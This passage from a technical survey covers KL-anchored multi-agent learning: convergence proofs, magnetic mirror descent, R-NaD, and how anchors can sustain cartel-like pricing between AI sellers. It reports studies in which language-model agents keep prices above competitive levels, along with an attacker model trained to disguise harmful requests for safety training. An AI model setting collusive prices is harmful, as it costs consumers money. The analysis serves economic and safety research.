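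*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proved such convergence for entropy-regularized players in zero-sum networks of any size, even if every player has a different β. The proof carries over to KL anchors because an anchor adds the same payoff term, β·log ρ(a), to qᵢ and qᵢ*, so the term cancels. The proof requires every player to have some anchor. In matching pennies, anchoring one player is enough to damp the swings, at half the rate of anchoring both, but in larger networks cycles can persist among players without anchors.

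The guarantee says nothing about how the path looks on the way. Take matching pennies with uniform references, and let u and v be the log-odds of heads for the row and column players. Near the centre they follow

du/dt = v − βu

dv/dt = −u − βv

The eigenvalues of this system are −β ± i. Because of the imaginary part, the players circle the centre once every 2π ≈ 6.3 units of time, and because of the real part, the swing shrinks by a factor of e every 1/β units. That takes about three turns at β = 0.05 and about eight at β = 0.02, so a run that stopped after one or two turns would look like cycling. To tell slow convergence from cycling, one has to compare successive swings. At β = 0.05, each is 27% smaller than the last, whereas in true cycling they stay the same size.

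### Magnetic mirror descent and the step size

Real training moves in finite steps, and these push the players outward. The update of Sokota and colleagues from the first section, with one KL penalty toward the reference and another toward the current policy, has the name *magnetic mirror descent*. Taking logarithms of its solution gives

log πₜ₊₁(a) = (1 − w) · log πₜ(a) + w · [log ρ(a) + qₜ(a)/β] + constant, with w = βη/(1 + βη)

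The bracket is the anchored best response to the opponent's current policy. Each player calculates the expected payoff of each action against that policy, forms this response, and moves a fraction w of the way toward it on the logarithmic scale.

In matching pennies with uniform references and β = η = 0.5, w is 0.2. Suppose the row player starts with a 0.8 probability of heads and the column player with 0.5. Heads and tails earn the row player the same, so its anchored best response is 50/50 and it moves to 0.75. Because the row player favours heads, the column player earns more from tails and moves to 0.38. After a second update they are at 0.67 and 0.31. Their path is starting to turn, since the row player is moving back toward 0.5 while the column player is still moving away from it.

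Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players of a zero-sum game update in this way and η is at most β/L², then D shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ at every update. Shrinkage by a constant factor is called *linear* convergence, and here it holds for the last policies, not their average. L is the most that the expected rewards can change per unit of change in the policies. For a simple reward table, L is at most the largest absolute reward. The theorem also covers non-uniform references.

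How strict is the condition? In matching pennies L is 1, so the theorem requires η ≤ β. Near the centre, one can work out the exact limit. An update rotates the pair of log-odds and stretches it by √(1+η²), while the anchor divides it by 1 + ηβ. The swing shrinks only if the division wins, which for β below 1 means

η < 2β/(1 − β²)

The theorem's limit on step size is therefore too strict by a factor of about two when β is small. But convergence near the centre is fastest at exactly η = β, so larger steps don't help.

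| β | Step size allowed by the theorem | Limit near the centre | Updates to halve D at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 278 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1,733 |

Halving a small β makes convergence about four times slower. A training run with a weak anchor can therefore end before play converges, even when theory guarantees that it eventually would. With a proximal term alone (β = 0), nothing offsets the stretching, so play spirals outward. At η = 0.1, the size of the swing doubles in about 140 updates, or a little over two cycles.

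These figures apply when both players update at the same time, as they do when one batch of games trains both. If the column player instead responds to the row player's new policy, the outward push disappears near the centre of matching pennies, and play that starts there converges for any step size below 2/(1−β). At β = 0.05 and η = 0.5, D then halves about every 14 updates instead of every 278.

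A similar condition holds when a language model plays against a copy of itself and its reward is the probability that a judge prefers its reply. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that each update multiplies the KL divergence from equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ if η is at most 4β/(1+4β²). This agrees with Sokota and colleagues' limit after subtracting ½ from every reward, which makes L equal to ½ without changing any incentives. The remaining difference comes from a slightly different definition of step size.

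### Three or more players

Outside zero-sum games, G can be positive, and then the anchor has to outweigh it. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and all references are uniform. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2 and −1 otherwise. Player 2 earns the same for matching player 3, and player 3 for *not* matching player 1. At every β, the only anchored equilibrium is for all three to choose 50/50. If player 1 leaned toward heads, player 3 would lean toward tails, player 2 would follow player 3, and player 1 would follow player 2 toward tails, which is a contradiction.

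Near this equilibrium the log-odds follow

du₁/dt = u₂ − βu₁

du₂/dt = u₃ − βu₂

du₃/dt = −u₁ − βu₃

with eigenvalues −1 − β and ½ − β ± 0.87i. If β is below 0.5, two of them have a positive real part, and the swings grow. They can't grow without limit, because the anchor keeps every player's log-odds within 2/β. With no other equilibrium to settle at, the players keep moving from almost every starting point. At β = 0.25, each player's probability of heads ends up swinging between about 1% and 99%. Above 0.5, the formula for dD/dt shows that every starting point leads to the centre. A developer who had proved that this game has a unique equilibrium would still not know whether training reaches it.

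The players together earn more by cycling than at equilibrium, where each earns 0 on average. D returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so G must balance the anchor's pull. In this game G is the three players' total reward, so that total is positive, even after subtracting the KL penalties. Hussain and colleagues give a general condition under which players whose learning never settles earn more in total than they would at equilibrium.

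Their threshold from the previous section, β > δ·(N−1), guarantees convergence as well as uniqueness. In the three-player game it requires β above 4, eight times the true value. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, tighten it for networks in which each player's reward is a sum over games with its neighbours. They prove that learning converges to a unique equilibrium if

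β > ½ · δ_S · d

where d is the largest number of neighbours that any player has, and δ_S measures how far the payoffs of two neighbours are from cancelling. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, δ_S is zero and any positive β will do.

The three-player game extends to a ring of N players in which each matches the next and the last mismatches the first. Its true threshold is cos(π/N), which can be set against the two guarantees:

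| Players in the ring | True threshold for β | Network guarantee | General guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (matching pennies) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 2 | 198 |

The anchor strength required by the general guarantee grows with every added player, though the true threshold never exceeds 1. The strength needed depends on d, the number of others each player affects directly, so a long chain of models that each respond to one neighbour may need no stronger anchor than a short one. In a market where every firm competes with every other, d is N − 1, so the strength required by the network guarantee also grows with each added firm.

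### Games with a potential

Aligned interests make a strong anchor unnecessary. In a potential game with potential Φ, consider the function

Φ(π) − β · Σᵢ KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ)

Each player's incentive, including the penalty, follows this one function. In continuous time, the function increases as the players learn, so they can't return to a point they have left. Hussain and colleagues show that learning converges at any positive β for a slightly wider class of games, in which each player's incentive may be a fixed multiple of the one given by the potential. The players may still reach any of several equilibria, as in the coordination games of the previous section.

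Even then, agents can cycle if they take large steps simultaneously. In the game of two conventions, with β = 0.25 and uniform references, suppose one agent starts with its policy from the equilibrium that favours A and the other with its policy from the one that favours B. If both move all the way to their anchored best response at each update, they swap conventions every time and match only 4% of the time. If they take turns instead, the first to move adopts the other's convention and both keep it.

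### Conversations in which everything is visible

In all the games so far, the players choose at the same time. In a debate or negotiation, they often take turns. If every player can see the whole transcript, a turn-taking game has exactly one anchored equilibrium for any β above zero, any number of players and any rewards, as long as the game has a last turn and the references give every reply some probability.

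The proof works backward from the end. At the last turn the mover faces fixed rewards, so its best policy is the single-learner formula from the first section. One turn earlier, the mover can calculate what each reply will lead to, so it also faces fixed values. In general, at transcript h,

π(a|h) = ρ(a|h) · exp(Q(h,a)/β) / Z(h)

where Q(h,a) is the mover's expected reward after reply a, minus the penalties it will pay later, and Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The position is worth β·log Z(h) to the mover. Every other player averages its own Q over the mover's policy. Each step has one solution, and each transcript occurs with positive probability, so no player can leave its behaviour at some transcript unspecified or suboptimal. Learning can follow the same order. The last mover's target does not depend on anyone else's policy, and once it has nearly learned that target, the player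 before it faces nearly fixed values. With exact values at every transcript, no cycle can persist.

KL anchoring can rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats, as a small bargaining game shows. A proposer offers either an even split of 1 or a greedy split that keeps 0.8, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Without KL penalties, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer offers an even split because the responder would reject a greedy one. With uniform references and β = 0.1, the responder accepts the greedy offer 88% of the time, since 0.2 is better than nothing, and the proposer makes it 89% of the time. But a threat that rewards alone would not sustain can survive if the reference model already tends to carry it out. If the responder's reference rejects greedy offers 90% of the time, the responder accepts them only 45% of the time at equilibrium, and the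 proposer makes them only 20% of the time.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-stage case of this argument. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request, and a defender model answers the rewritten request. Both models have KL anchors, and their rewards are not exact opposites. For each rewritten request, the defender has one best anchored response, whatever the attacker's policy, and these responses determine the attacker's best policy.

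The argument has a gap, because the defender sees the rewritten request but not the seed. If the same text could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker produces it from each, and therefore on the attacker's policy. Paulus and colleagues let the defender's solution also depend on the seed, which gives the defender information that the deployed model lacks. The proof is sound if the defender can infer the seed from the rewritten text, but an attacker rewarded for disguising harmful requests as harmless ones has an incentive to prevent this.

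### Private information

The same difficulty affects any conversation in which one player knows something the other doesn't, such as a reservation price, secret instructions, or hidden reasoning it carries from one turn to the next. Backward induction fails because a player can't tell exactly which situation it is in, and its beliefs about that depend on the other's policy. The zero-sum proof also fails when these conversations last several turns.

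The trouble lies in the penalty. Over a whole conversation, a player's expected KL cost is

β · Σ_h P(h) · KL(π(·|h)‖ρ(·|h))

where P(h) is the probability of reaching situation h. That probability depends partly on the opponent. Suppose a negotiator's reference already handles friendly openings well, but a hostile opening calls for a policy with a divergence of 2 from the reference. At β = 0.1, a hostile opening costs the negotiator 0.2 in penalties, and the opponent gains nothing from this. Once penalties count, the players' payoffs no longer sum to a constant. In a one-shot game each player could ignore the other's penalty because it had no way to change it, and both the uniqueness proof and G = 0 relied on that.

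Perolat and colleagues repair the proof with two alternative changes to the penalty, neither of which is part of the usual KL penalty in language-model training. The first divides the penalty in each situation by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance lead there, so that the opponent no longer affects the expected penalty. The distance to equilibrium then shrinks as exp(−βt), but the penalty becomes very large in rarely visited situations, which makes learning from samples noisy. The second applies to two-player zero-sum games and adds each player's penalty to its opponent's reward, so that the rewards still sum to zero. This avoids the division but slows the guaranteed rate to exp(−ζβt), where ζ is the smallest probability with which the opponent and chance reach any decision point during learning.

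Anchored learning can converge even where no proof guarantees it. Sokota and colleagues' theorem covers sequential games only when the penalty depends solely on a player's own moves. They also tested the ordinary version of the method, which updates separately at each decision point, on two small poker games, a version of liar's dice and a small board game with hidden moves. It converged in all four, though these games are tiny compared with a conversation.

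### Moving the reference

Even when learning converges, a fixed anchor leaves the players at a biased equilibrium. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind a strong Stratego program, removes the bias by replacing the reference. Perolat and colleagues developed the theory:

1. Start with a reference for each player, usually uniform.
2. Change player i's reward to rᵢ − β·log(πᵢ/ρᵢ) + β·log(πⱼ/ρⱼ), where j is the opponent. This is the second repair above.
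3. Train until the policies reach the equilibrium of the changed game.
4. Make those policies the new references and return to step 2.

Let π* now be an equilibrium of the original game and πₖ the policies after round k. In one-shot games, summing over players,

KL(π*‖πₖ) ≤ KL(π*‖πₖ₋₁) − KL(πₖ‖πₖ₋₁)

Every replacement brings the players closer to π* unless the policies have stopped changing. In that case, the penalty is zero at the current policies, so they are an equilibrium of the original game.

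In matching pennies with β = 1, suppose the row player's first reference plays heads with probability 0.8 and the column player's with probability 0.5. The next three pairs of references are about (0.67, 0.33), (0.51, 0.33) and (0.41, 0.41). The references spiral inward, and after ten replacements both are within about 0.01 of one half. Near (0.5, 0.5), each replacement multiplies the distance from that point in log-odds by β/√(1+β²), which is 0.71 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 0.1. A weak anchor therefore needs fewer replacements, but it makes training within each round slower.

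Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for games whose equilibria are all interior, but only conjecture it for the rest. Holeček and Lisý (2026) state in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD provably converges, without mentioning this condition. The proof also assumes that training solves each round exactly. In their poker experiments, Perolat and colleagues instead changed the reference on a fixed schedule, blending the old one into the new one over the first half of each interval. R-NaD also needs the opponent's action probabilities to compute the reward, and these are readily available in self-play but not when two companies train separate models.

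Magnetic mirror descent needs no such access, so a version whose reference also moves would be useful. Sokota and colleagues tested a reference that trails the policy, moving 5% of the way toward it on a logarithmic scale at each update. The method appeared to converge to the Nash equilibrium in small games, possibly much faster than with a fixed reference and a gradually weakening β. They did not prove convergence for either variant, and Holeček and Lisý wrote in 2026 that they knew of no such result. That may be too sweeping, since *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) claims last-iterate convergence for language-model alignment in its full title.

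The faster a trailing reference follows the policy, the less it damps the cycling. Let κ be the rate at which the reference's log-odds close the gap to the policy's. Near the centre of matching pennies, with a small β and continuous learning, the swings shrink at a rate of about β/(1+κ²) instead of β. At κ = 3, the reference would close 90% of a gap in an eighth of a cycle, and only a tenth of the damping remains. Language-model recipes that periodically reset the reference to the current policy resemble R-NaD if training settles between resets. If the resets come much faster than the players circle, the penalty provides almost no damping. In either case, the penalty no longer ties the model to the original base model, which was usually its purpose.

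### Learning from samples

The convergence results above mostly assume that each player knows the exact expected reward of every action. A language model is trained only on the rewards of the replies it samples, and the resulting noise can keep a stable system moving. Suppose that, near the centre of matching pennies, each estimate of the reward difference between heads and tails has a random error with standard deviation s. If β is small and η = β, the step size that converges fastest with exact rewards, the log-odds keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about s. Cutting η to β/10 reduces this to 0.23·s but slows convergence. Small cycles that never die out may therefore come from sampling noise rather than from the game.

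The anchor also reduces the loss from estimation error, which several papers from 2026 exploit. Estimates based on n samples typically have errors ε of about 1/√n. An error of ε in the rewards shifts the log-probabilities of an anchored policy by about ε/β. The resulting loss is β times a KL divergence, by the identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*) from the first section, and this divergence grows with the square of the shift when the shift is small. The loss is therefore roughly ε²/β, or 1/(βn), whereas an unanchored player could lose as much as 1/√n.

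*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves a rate of about 1/n for zero-sum games when the data come from a fixed log of past play. It also gives a self-play algorithm whose final policies, not just their average, approach the equilibrium of the estimated game. Chen and Zhang obtain the same rate for games that are close to potential games, up to an error that depends on α, the game's distance from an exact potential game. Like magnetic mirror descent, their algorithm moves each player's policy part of the way toward its anchored best response on a logarithmic scale.

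Learners that collect their own data need a different measure, *regret*, which is the total shortfall accumulated during learning. Nayak, Yang and colleagues prove two bounds on it in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*. After T rounds, one bound grows like log(T)/β and the other grows roughly like √T, whatever β is. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic bound is tighter after 10,000 rounds only if β is above about 0.09, and after a million rounds only if β is above about 0.014. The algorithms add bonuses that encourage the players to try uncertain actions, which standard language-model recipes don't do.

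The obstacle for logged data is coverage. Chen and Zhang assume that the log contains enough games in which one player deviates from its reference while the others follow theirs. This is easier to check than the usual assumption, which depends on a still-unknown equilibrium. But if the deviating player may use any policy, the coverage constant is at least the number of replies that player could give. That number is enormous for a language model, so the fast rate means little unless one restricts the policies the model could learn.

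## Theory: cooperation and collusion in repeated play

Learners that settle may still settle on an outcome that suits them and harms everyone else. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which to ask whether an anchor makes this more likely:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

For two sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so without an anchor both sellers defect if they play only one round.

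An anchor can sustain cooperation in three ways. The reference model may cooperate whatever the partner does (*inherited restraint*). It may cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors (*inherited reciprocity*). Or it may retaliate only occasionally, and training makes retaliation common because it increases reward (*learned punishment*).

Rewards in this game run from 0 to 5. If rewards in language-model training span a range of 1, the published coefficients of 0.02 and 0.04 correspond to β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 here.

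### Inherited restraint

Suppose the players meet once and both references cooperate 95% of the time. If the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 1 + 4x. In the anchored equilibrium both players use the same x, which solves

log[x/(1−x)] = log 19 − (1 + x)/β

The players cooperate 76% of the time at β = 1, 49% at β = 0.5 and 0.09% at β = 0.1. Only the KL penalty sustains this cooperation, since there is no later round in which players could punish defection. At β = 1, a player that dropped its anchor and always defected would earn 1.35 more per round, and its partner would cooperate as often as before.

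The more reliably the reference models cooperate, the weaker the KL anchor can be while still sustaining cooperation. If both references defect only once in a million rounds, the players still cooperate 42% of the time at β = 0.1. In practice they might cooperate more, since training would rarely sample a defection.

Inherited restraint produces a cartel-like outcome, with customers paying the same high price as under collusion. It is not collusion by the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) adopts, because that definition requires punishment for deviating. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that some researchers call any price above the competitive level "algorithmic collusion", since the price is what hurts consumers, while others reserve the term for behaviour that several firms jointly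 sustain.

### Inherited reciprocity

Suppose the players meet twice, and in the second round the reference cooperates 95% of the time if both cooperated in the first and 30% of the time otherwise. At β = 1, solving the second round on its own gives each player an expected payoff, net of the KL penalty, of 2.51 after mutual cooperation and 1.26 after a defection. A player that defects on a cooperator in the first round therefore gains 2 immediately but loses 1.25 in the second, for a net gain of 0.75. If the first-round reference also cooperates 95% of the time, first-round cooperation rises to 90%, from 76% in the one-round game.

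| β | Cooperation in a single round | Later loss from defecting on a cooperator | Cooperation in the first of two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 1.25 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.76 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 8% | −0.21 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | −0.26 | 0.09% |

The negative entries arise because, with a weak anchor, both players defect in the last round whatever happened before, and the KL penalty for defecting is larger after mutual cooperation. In that case the reference cooperates 95% of the time, and the penalty is about 0.30 at β = 0.1. After a defection, the reference already defects 70% of the time, so the penalty is only 0.04. The players are therefore slightly better off if someone has already defected. The sign changes at about β = 0.26, and below that the same reciprocal reference discourages first-round cooperation.

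Two rounds are too few for retaliation to outweigh the gain from defecting. Suppose instead that the same reference rule applies in every round, and that players value each round at 0.9 times the one before (a *discount factor* of 0.9). At β = 1, a player who defects on a cooperator with two rounds still to come gains 2 but loses 2.14 from the later rounds. In a long game the loss is about 4.5, nearly all of it reward. The players cooperate 99.6% of the time after mutual cooperation and 34% after a defection. Between sellers, this would be collusion in Harrington's sense, with a punishment that came from the base model. At β = 0.2, working back from a known last round gives defection however long the game is.

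This differs from the standard result for players without anchors. As *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) explains, if the prisoner's dilemma has a known last round, only mutual defection survives backward induction, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, hence nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. An anchor prevents this because play in the last round still depends on earlier rounds. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a similar 1982 result from economics, that cooperation can be rational in a finite game if there is some chance that the partner isn't fully rational and the game is long enough. Anchored players don't need that uncertainty, because each one's penalty makes it behave like a partner who isn't fully rational.

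Pretrained models may well already have a rule of this kind. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) prompted models to set prices but did not train them to do so. The models set prices above the competitive level, which the paper attributes partly to concerns about price wars.

### The folk theorem and learned punishment

If the game has no known last round, retaliation can support cooperation without any anchor. Under *grim trigger*, a player cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Defecting against such a player gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later round, and at a discount factor of 0.9 those losses add up to 18. The milder *tit-for-tat* strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

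The *folk theorem* generalizes this. For any average rewards that the players can jointly reach and that give each of them more than it could secure alone (here, 1), some equilibrium delivers those rewards if the players care enough about the future. These outcomes include mutual cooperation, but also a lopsided pattern in which one player averages 4 and the other 1.5, so the theorem predicts very little by itself. Learning doesn't remove the ambiguity, since *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that a wide class of reinforcement learners converges to any strict equilibrium of the repeated game when started close enough to it.

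A smaller game shows how an anchor cuts down the possibilities. Let each player choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting, and score each pairing by its discounted average reward per round:

| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

If the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability s, tit-for-tat earns 1.7s − 0.1 more than always defecting, so it does better when s exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold is low because a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses in only one round, while two tit-for-tat players gain in every round.

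With an anchor of β = 0.2 on the choice of strategy, players who start from references that use tit-for-tat 0.1% of the time end up using it 0.06% of the time. If the references use it 10% of the time, the players end up using it 99.7% of the time. Both references mostly defect. In the 10% case, training created the punishment regime by amplifying the small amount of retaliation already in the reference.

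This is a coordination game, like the earlier choice between two conventions, so the same kinds of threshold apply. At β = 0.2, the only equilibrium has both players mostly defecting if the reference share of tit-for-tat is below 0.7%. Above 7.6%, only the tit-for-tat equilibrium exists. In between, both exist, and players who start at their references stay at the defecting one. If β is above 0.425, there is a single equilibrium whatever the reference. For larger menus of strategies, the general condition of Hussain and colleagues guarantees a single equilibrium once β exceeds 5, but at that strength the players barely depart from their references. A strong anchor thus replaces the folk theorem's many equilibria with one close to the base model's behavior, while a weak anchor can leave several, and which one the players reach depends on where they start.

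The calculation leaves out a third strategy, unconditional cooperation. When nearly everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players behave identically and earn the same reward, so the anchor keeps them in roughly the same proportions as in the reference model. But defection earns more than cooperation unless more than five-ninths of the cooperators would retaliate. A cooperative reference model that seldom retaliates can therefore undermine cooperation that one more prone to retaliate would sustain.

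The form of retaliation also matters. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners who remember one round can reach *Pavlov*, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value and usually takes the highest-valued action. Two Pavlov players answer a defection with a single round of mutual defection. With the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.9, the defector loses 1.8 in that round after gaining 2 from defecting, so defection is slightly profitable. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, find the same weakness in a worked example with a discount factor of 0.95, where the best response exploits Pavlov but cooperates with tit-for-tat.

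Gradually removing an anchor is another way to select an equilibrium. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) starts with records of people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its solver penalizes departures from human play and gradually reduces the penalty to zero. The resulting policy cooperates 83% of the time after mutual cooperation (people did so 86% of the time), 48% after only the partner defected (people, 35%) and 14% after both defected (people, 13%). These small changes turned human play into a near-equilibrium. The most a player could gain by deviating fell from 0.47 to 0.00014, on a scale where mutual defection earns 0.33.

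A central solver that knew the rules computed both policies together, and its penalty applied to how often each situation and action occurred over the whole game, so this result is not a forecast of how separately trained language models will behave. When Gemp and colleagues used an entropy bonus instead, their solver again found reciprocation, but two other methods ended in mutual defection. The method used to compute the equilibrium can therefore matter as much as the regularizer.

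Noise can also determine how long cooperation lasts. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies learners that remember one round and, like anchored players, never stop experimenting. They don't settle into cooperation permanently, and the share of time they spend cooperating depends on how stable the cooperative equilibrium is against their own experiments.

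### High prices that no one enforces

Inherited restraint needs a cooperative reference, but learners with no reference can also keep prices high without punishing each other. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study Q-learners that cannot retaliate because they have no memory of past play. Two players each hold $2 and decide whether to put it into a pool, which grows by a factor g and is split equally. At g = 1.8, each player earns $3.60 if both invest, but a player who holds back while the other invests earns $3.80. Holding back is also better when the other player holds back.

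The learners nevertheless invest much of the time, because each updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken:

1. While both invest, an occasional experiment with holding back earns 3.80, and the estimate for holding back rises.
2. Eventually one player switches, and the other soon follows.
3. Both now earn 2, so the estimate for holding back falls quickly.
4. Neither has invested lately, so the estimate for investing still reflects the time when both did. Both go back to investing.

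Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. They prove that, for players with identical starting estimates, it can persist if the players experiment less often than a threshold. At g = 1.8, the threshold is two-thirds of the time. Below the threshold, players with suitable starting estimates cooperate at least half the time. The effect disappears if the algorithm updates every action's estimate at the same speed.

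That last condition suggests that language-model training may be less prone to the problem. If all the replies that GRPO compares face the same version of the opponent, none of its estimates come from an earlier phase of play. A method that relies on a slowly updated value estimate has less protection. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a theorem about GRPO.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) finds, in contrast to Banchio and Mantegazza, that only the competitive outcome survives in the long run in price-undercutting games and the prisoner's dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate shrink, while Xu and Zhao keep it fixed and let the rate of experimentation shrink toward zero. But the time to reach the competitive outcome grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, because experiments with unprofitable low prices keep restoring the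 inflated estimates that competition had lowered. If at least one player stops making such experiments, prices fall within a manageable time. A simulation that ends with high prices may therefore have stopped too early, but a real market might not run long enough to reach the competitive outcome either.

Firms' initial estimates can lock them into high prices permanently once they stop experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, for Q-learning firms, some initial estimates guarantee this and random ones lead to it with positive probability. The paper calls one such outcome "naive collusion" because it involves no punishment, so an auditor who forced one firm to cut its price would see no retaliation.

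*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high without threats even when neither seller is failing to optimize, contrary to what economists usually argue. One seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which over time does at least as well as the best single fixed price would have done. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts. The second seller can choose that distribution so that both earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. If the first seller uses a somewhat stricter kind of learning algorithm, the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither seller could earn more by switching to a different one.

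Here commitment, rather than threats, keeps prices high, and an anchor is a form of commitment. A seller with a strong enough anchor hardly reacts to its rival, much like the seller with the fixed distribution. If its reference sets suitable high prices, a rival that learns without an anchor may do best by pricing high too. One anchored seller would then be enough to support a cartel-like outcome. By contrast, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in the simplest pricing game become competitive when both sellers use certain standard no-regret methods, including multiplicative weights, the unanchored update from the first section.

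A remedy aimed at retaliation would miss all of these cases. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) changes each learner's reward based on how much its behavior after a rival's deviation differs from its behavior after cooperation. This addresses reciprocity and learned punishment, but not a seller that prices high whatever its rivals do, because its behavior shows no difference to penalize.

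### When rivals share a base model

The anchor works the same way whether the players are teammates or competitors. Restraint is welcome when it stops two software agents from grabbing a shared resource, but between two sellers it costs their customers money. The anchor can preserve the first kind without the second only if the reference cooperates when the prompt describes a team and competes when it describes a market. If the reference doesn't make that distinction, lowering β to erode one kind of restraint also erodes the other, and raising it preserves both.

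Restraint also lowers a player's payoff when its rival doesn't share it. Suppose two players play a single round at β = 1, and the first player's reference cooperates 95% of the time while the second's cooperates 5%. The first player still cooperates 87% of the time and earns 0.15, while the second almost always defects and earns 4.48. A developer whose model did this badly would soon weaken the anchor or change the base model. If both models come from the same cooperative base, each earns 2.71, and neither developer has such an obvious reason to look for a fault.

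Learned punishment also depends on the players' references matching. In the tit-for-tat game at β = 0.2, two players whose references give tit-for-tat a 10% share both end up playing it almost always. If one of them is paired instead with a player whose reference share is 0.1%, both end up defecting, with tit-for-tat shares of 6% and 0.1%. This is the main argument against a shared reference, because rivals who start from the same base model start with the same conventions and don't need to communicate to find them. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed that matching conventions can also be benign. Agents trained only against each other often reached conventions that failed with an existing group, and a small amount of imitation made them much more likely to fit in.

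*Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents the closest formal model. Two sellers take advice from one AI model, which has some propensity to recommend high prices, and its developer periodically retrains it on both sellers' results. If the recommendations follow the propensity only loosely, competitive pricing is the only stable outcome. If they follow it more closely than a critical level, high prices are also stable, and the initial propensity determines which outcome occurs. Using different providers, adding noise or ignoring some of the advice all push the market toward competition. The sellers in this model share one AI throughout, whereas two separately trained models with a common reference share only the starting point and the pull back toward it. The result therefore applies to them by analogy at most.

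Firms can benefit from correlated predictions even without retraining their models. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* models firms whose predictions about customers agree because the firms use similar data or pretrained models. More agreement leaves consumers worse off, and as consumers become more sensitive to price, firms have a stronger incentive to accept less accurate predictions in order to coordinate.

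Starting out identical can hurt the players themselves when they need to take different roles. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that identically initialized learners in such games keep symmetric policies and converge to an equilibrium in which both randomize, even though a slight difference between them would lead them away from it.

Experiments with prompted models give the shared-reference argument only mixed support. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between the sellers weaken collusion, except for differences in model size, possibly because the smaller model follows the larger one's high price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that pairs of the same model don't collude more strongly than mixed pairs, and that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion. Neither experiment trained the models against each other, so the results are evidence about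 the habits a reference model would supply, not about how anchored learning would affect those habits.

Those habits vary widely. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in about 99% of rounds, while copies of Llama-3.1 8B, given a more competitive prompt, sold below cost for most of the game. Two sellers anchored to Claude would inherit its high prices, while two anchored to Llama under that prompt would start a price war.

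## Experiments in board games and Diplomacy

Researchers can test the convergence theory directly in board and card games by letting anchored learners play one another and calculating how far the result is from equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues did this in 2022 for magnetic mirror descent, the update that penalizes distance from both a fixed reference and the current policy. They used four one-shot games built from positions in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player, and four small sequential games with hidden information. The largest sequential game, Leduc poker, has 9,300 possible histories before the end of play.

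### Small games with hidden information

In the one-shot games, the distance to the quantal response equilibrium shrank exponentially, as the theorem predicts. Two rival algorithms with similar guarantees also converged exponentially. The ordinary version of the method converged in the sequential games too, although it has no guarantee there. For those games, Sokota and colleagues set the step size to a tenth of β.

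They also tested the two variants that aim for the Nash equilibrium itself, one with a weakening β and one with a trailing reference, against counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving small poker-like games. Both variants matched or beat ordinary CFR, though an improved version, CFR+, did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reduced exploitability to about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the method in Perolat and colleagues' 2020 paper had needed 200,000. Magnetic mirror descent reached these results with its current policies, whereas CFR's guarantee covers only the average of its policies.

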